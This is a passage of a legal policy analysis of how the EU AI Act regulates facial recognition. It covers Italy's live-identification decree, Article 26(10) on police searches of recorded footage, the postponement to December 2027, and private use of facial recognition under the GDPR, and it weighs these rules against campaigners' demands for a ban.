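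Euronews' *Riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that criticism from the opposition held up a vote in the Chamber on 30 July. That week a Commission spokesperson said that facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces was a prohibited practice, and Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as calling this "a clear ban". That was too simple, because the Act allows exceptions, which Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026) noted when reporting the warning.

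The cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) describes the decree's Article 8, which sets rules for live identification. Police may use live identification to prevent a specific and serious threat, such as a terrorist attack, and to search for missing people or victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They must build a separate database for each purpose, from police archives or other lawfully acquired images, and delete it when the authorisation expires.

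These are the Act's first two exceptions. Italy seems to have used the third as well, because the draft decree provided separately for live identification in criminal proceedings and the final decree amends the code of criminal procedure.

The government made its main concessions on cameras at squares, stadiums and marches. Vinciguerra (2026) reports in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* that the authorities may keep footage from such places for seven days but may not process the faces in advance. They may run facial recognition on it only after a crime, and only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect.

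Reports differ on who authorises a live search. Il Post, citing Il Sole 24 Ore, reported that a prosecutor does. In urgent cases, the police could start after telling the prosecutor orally, request authorisation within 24 hours, and wait up to another 24 for the decision, so a search could run for two days without approval. *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (il Giornale, 2026) and reports in other outlets described a double check by prosecutor and judge. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said that the two would share the task but did not explain how.

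The Act requires authorisation from a "judicial authority" or an independent administrative one, but Article 5 does not specify whether a prosecutor qualifies. This matters because a prosecutor is a party to the case.

The decree became Legislative Decree 160/2026, and its rules have applied since 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). A day later, McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026) reported that Italy had begun to deploy the technology. Each search still needs its own authorisation, so the start of the legal power does not by itself show that police have scanned a crowd.

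Italy's government treated the exceptions as a blueprint, as the coalition had predicted governments would. It presented the decree as bringing Italian law into line with the AI Act, although the Act does not require any member state to allow live identification. The Act's limits also had some effect, since the government tightened the decree within days of the Commission's warning. Vinciguerra describes another source of pressure, a week of conflict between two governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia. It is not yet known whether the conditions will keep live identification rare, and the number of authorisations will be the first real evidence.

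### National security and sandboxes

None of these conditions apply to systems used exclusively for national security. An intelligence service could run live facial recognition in a city square without authorisation or notification under the Act, though other laws might still prevent it. EDRi calls this exclusion a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and cites the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which argues that the EU treaties do not allow blanket security exceptions. The exclusion would no longer cover the system if the police also used it to look for robbers, because its use would not be exclusively for national security.

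A second concern is regulatory sandboxes, in which developers can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Korff fears that police could use a sandbox to try out live identification on the public without an impact assessment or registration, and Austria's statement raised similar concerns. EDRi considers the point unsettled and suggests that the Law Enforcement Directive would still require the police to consult the data protection authority. One could also reasonably argue that scanning real passers-by counts as using the system, even if the police call it a test, and so falls under the ban. But the Act does not explicitly rule out trials, as demand 5 would have.

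The Act does not meet demand 3, that the ban should have no exceptions. Lawmakers halved the list of offences and added conditions, but all three exceptions remain. A member state can meet the demand within its own borders by banning live identification or by never passing a law to allow it.

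## Recorded footage and users other than the police: regulated, not banned

The ban on live identification does not cover a detective who searches last month's CCTV recordings for a face, or a supermarket that scans customers as they walk in. The Act treats the systems they use as high-risk.

Annex III, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists remote biometric identification systems without distinguishing between live and recorded use, or between police and other users. It includes them only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". Anyone who runs a search therefore still needs a legal basis outside the annex.

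### Duties of providers and deployers

Providers of most systems in Annex III carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider of a remote identification system may also do so if it has applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. Otherwise, an outside body must examine its documentation and quality management. For systems meant for the police, the market surveillance authority acts as that body. EDRi is therefore only partly right when it says in its guide that biometric systems must go to an outside assessor.

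The recitals of the Digital Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union, confirm that biometrics is currently the only area of Annex III in which outside bodies are involved in checking systems. The standards that providers need in order to assess their own systems are late. Once they are ready, a company could sell a face recognition system to a shopping centre without any outside check.

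Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk must stop using it and alert the provider and the market surveillance authority.

Public authorities must also register their use in an EU database and assess its impact on fundamental rights. Private companies do not have to register, and the police register only limited information, in a section closed to the public. *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis by EDRi, Amnesty International and other groups, criticises both points. It adds that the impact assessment requires deployers to list the risks to people, but does not explicitly require them to decide whether those risks are acceptable.

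### Article 26(10), step by step

Article 26(10) adds rules for post-remote identification, mostly aimed at the police. When the police use it in an investigation to search for a particular person suspected or convicted of an offence, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. To ask afterwards, they do not have to show that the case was urgent, as they would for a live search. The Act sets no deadline for a decision on the request.

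The authorisation can come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and can be reviewed by a court. For live searches, the Act requires the administrative authority to be independent, but Article 26(10), which covers recorded footage, omits the word "independent". EDRi warned that in some countries a police body can grant administrative authorisation for live searches, and the omission makes this more likely for recorded ones. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

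The police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", as long as they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

The police may never use recorded identification "in an untargeted way, without any link to" one of the following:

- a criminal offence
- a criminal proceeding
- a genuine threat of an offence, whether present or foreseeable
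- the search for a specific missing person

It is unclear how much this rules out. On a strict reading, a search must be targeted and have one of these links. On a loose reading, a search is untargeted only if it has no such link, so police could identify everyone at a march because they feared that someone there might commit an offence. Recital 95 supports the strict reading. Under it, searches should be targeted in terms of people, place and time and use a closed set of lawfully acquired footage, and police should not use them to get around the ban on live identification. But a recital only guides interpretation, and the article could have been much clearer.

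The police may not arrest someone, or make any other decision with adverse legal effects for that person, solely because the system produced a match. The two-person check on each match applies here too, although national or EU law can waive it for the police where it would be disproportionate.

Each use must go into the police file, which the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority can ask to see. Deployers must also send both authorities an annual report, which may combine many searches. Deployers can leave out sensitive operational data in both cases. The police must notify the data protection authority of each live search, so it learns less about searches of recorded footage than about live ones.

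Member states may adopt stricter laws. In an open letter of March 2024, AlgorithmWatch (2024) and other groups urged the German parliament to do so for both live and recorded identification. The German government has since moved in the opposite direction with its bills on police face searches. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann responded by calling for a ban on biometric mass recognition by both public and private bodies.

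### A burglar and a courier

If a camera behind a shop records an unknown man forcing the door, the police need no authorisation under the Act to compare a still of his face with their database of photographs. This search is exempt because they are identifying a potential suspect for the first time and the footage links him directly to the burglary. A paper published by the German Bundestag interprets the exemption in the same way.

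Suppose the police already suspect a woman of carrying drugs by train. They have her name and photograph, and want to search three months of recordings from the central station to find out when she travelled and whom she met. This is a targeted search for a known suspect, so they need authorisation, though they can start the search first and request it within 48 hours.

This difference makes some sense. The software in the burglary case compares one face from the footage with people already in a police database, while in the drugs case it has to analyse the faces of everyone who passed through the station in three months. If the police identify the burglar and then want to trace his movements through other cameras, they need authorisation for that second search.

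The exemption is harder to apply to crowds. If some people at a demonstration throw stones, the police need no authorisation to try to identify the throwers. They should not be able to do the same for everyone who stood nearby, because being present is not a fact directly linked to the offence. But no court or other outside body checks beforehand whether the police have limited the search to the throwers.

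### The limit to serious crimes

Both searches could concern any criminal offence, however minor. But when negotiators announced the deal in December 2023, the European Parliament said the police would use identification from recorded footage only to search for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) also listed this limit as part of the deal, but noted that the threshold for "serious" had not yet been set.

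The limit disappeared in the technical talks, where officials turned the political deal into legal text. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who worked on the Act in Parliament, said the changes to the rules on identifying people in recorded footage were not in the original agreement. The changes were in the text by 22 December, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*, which cites Politico. Spain held the Council presidency at the time, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that Hahn called it "unspeakable" that the Spanish text departed from the agreement on crucial points.

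Reclaim Your Face gave a similar account in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*. It said that Spain's negotiators had promised to change nothing of substance, and that national governments then pressed Parliament into deleting the limit. It added that France had reportedly led this effort ahead of the Paris Olympics, but did not say who reported it.

The coalition also describes the lost limit as "serious cross-border crimes", which is narrower than what Parliament announced. The exact wording of the limit is therefore uncertain, but Parliament's announcement leaves little doubt that there was one.

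In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of Parliament, wrote that under the Act cities could use facial recognition on CCTV recordings to remove homeless people for trespassing or to prosecute graffiti sprayers for damaging property. Article 26(10) does not rule out these uses if the conduct is a criminal offence, though the Law Enforcement Directive's strict necessity test might.

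### Are recorded searches less invasive?

Officers have more time to check a match in recorded footage, which is one reason for treating it differently. Some governments also wanted to protect ordinary detective work. In a statement to the Council dated 8 November 2022, the German government said that EU law must not rule out retrospective identification, for example when police evaluate evidence (Basic Thinking, 2023).

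The joint analysis calls recorded searches "just as invasive" as live ones and describes it as a big error to think that the extra time reduces the harm. The legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas suggest in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that recorded searches may be even more invasive, because they can draw on more data and take longer to process it. People may stay away from a public event if they fear being identified months later.

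These arguments are mostly about different harms. Extra time helps someone the software has matched wrongly, but not someone it has matched correctly, whose visit to a clinic or a protest the police can now discover. The coalition has the better argument on this second harm, because an archive lets police reconstruct where people went before anyone suspected them, while a live camera only shows where they are now.

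The German government's argument is stronger, but it justifies only some searches. It is a good reason to let police compare a burglar's face with a database, since the footage is evidence of the crime, but a weaker one for letting them analyse every face in months of station footage.

The joint analysis also claims that letting police search on suspicion of any crime sets a lower threshold than EU data protection law. That may be true of Article 26(10) alone, but the article leaves the Law Enforcement Directive's rules on biometric data in place, so police must still comply with those rules where they are stricter.

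The Act does not meet demand 2, that the ban should cover recorded material. Parliament's 2023 position would have met it in part.

### The delay to December 2027

The duties in Article 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amended Article 113 to postpone Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 26 is in Section 3, and the amended text makes no exception for paragraph 10. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date.

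The duty to ask a court for authorisation does not depend on standards or national authorities, so their lateness is a poor explanation for postponing it, though a reasonable one for postponing conformity assessments.

Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules cover a system already in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers, so on its wording a police force with an older system might not have to follow Article 26(10) until then.

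The exemption depends on when the first unit of a model went on the market. A police force could therefore buy a new copy of an old model in 2028 and still benefit from the exemption. A private company could keep using an unchanged older model indefinitely. AI components put in place before 2 August 2027 in the EU's large migration and border databases have a separate deadline of 31 December 2030.

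Until these dates, the Law Enforcement Directive and national law govern recorded searches by police, and the GDPR governs most other users.

### Is there a de facto ban?

Article 26(10) does not require a national law before police can identify people in recorded footage. It places duties directly on deployers and lets member states adopt stricter laws. EDRi claimed in its 2024 guide that police can use this kind of identification only if their country has updated its laws to meet the Act's conditions, and that the practice is "de-facto banned" until then. A similar claim about live identification would be correct, because Article 5 expressly requires a national law for it.

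Data protection law offers EDRi some support. Giannini and Tas report the European Data Protection Board's view that a country cannot create a legal basis simply by copying the directive's article on biometric data into national law. It needs a more specific provision, and as of December 2024 many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had none. Searches of recorded footage in such countries may well be illegal, but because of the directive, which predates the AI Act.

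A country may also have to decide which court or authority will handle requests under Article 26(10). If it has not decided by the time the rules start to apply, its police could struggle to search lawfully for known suspects, though they could still make initial identifications.

The claim also fits poorly with what police do. The coalition itself wrote in early 2024 that member states were using retrospective facial recognition "with abandon". Campaigners challenging these searches today would do better to rely on the directive than the AI Act.

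### Companies and other public bodies

Under the Act alone, a casino, a supermarket or a city's parks department could use remote identification, live or on recordings, if it followed the rules for high-risk systems.

The coalition complained that the limits on facial recognition would not apply to users other than the police. This is true of the authorisation requirement, which concerns criminal investigations. But the duty to submit annual reports covers deployers of post-remote systems in general. A supermarket that used such a system to search its recordings for a known shoplifter would apparently have to report this to the authorities once a year.

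EDRi reads the law more optimistically in its guide. It says in the summary that the Act treats any use by actors other than the police as "already prohibited", but later acknowledges that the Act does not ban live identification by these actors. EDRi relies on recital 39, according to which remote identification outside law enforcement "has already been subject to prohibition decisions by national data protection authorities". It concludes that no GDPR exception can ever justify such use.

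The recital records that some authorities have prohibited some uses, but it does not say that every use is illegal. The preceding sentence says that the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data "subject to limited exceptions". Annex III also suggests that some other uses are lawful, because lawmakers would have had little reason to list these systems there without mentioning the police if only the police could ever use them lawfully.

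EDRi's position on what the GDPR usually requires is better supported. One exception is explicit consent, which a shop cannot realistically obtain from everyone who walks past its camera. Another is substantial public interest, but this needs a basis in EU or national law, which a shop cannot create for itself. Most private face scanning of crowds is therefore probably illegal already. A government could still try to authorise some of it, for example at stadiums, and courts would have to decide whether the law was proportionate.

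A ban in the AI Act would have been easier to enforce. Someone complaining about a supermarket would only have had to show that it used the system, whereas under the GDPR the supermarket can argue that an exception applies. The Act does not meet demand 1, that the ban should bind private companies as well as public authorities. Member states can still go further, and EDRi suggests that they extend their own bans to all users.
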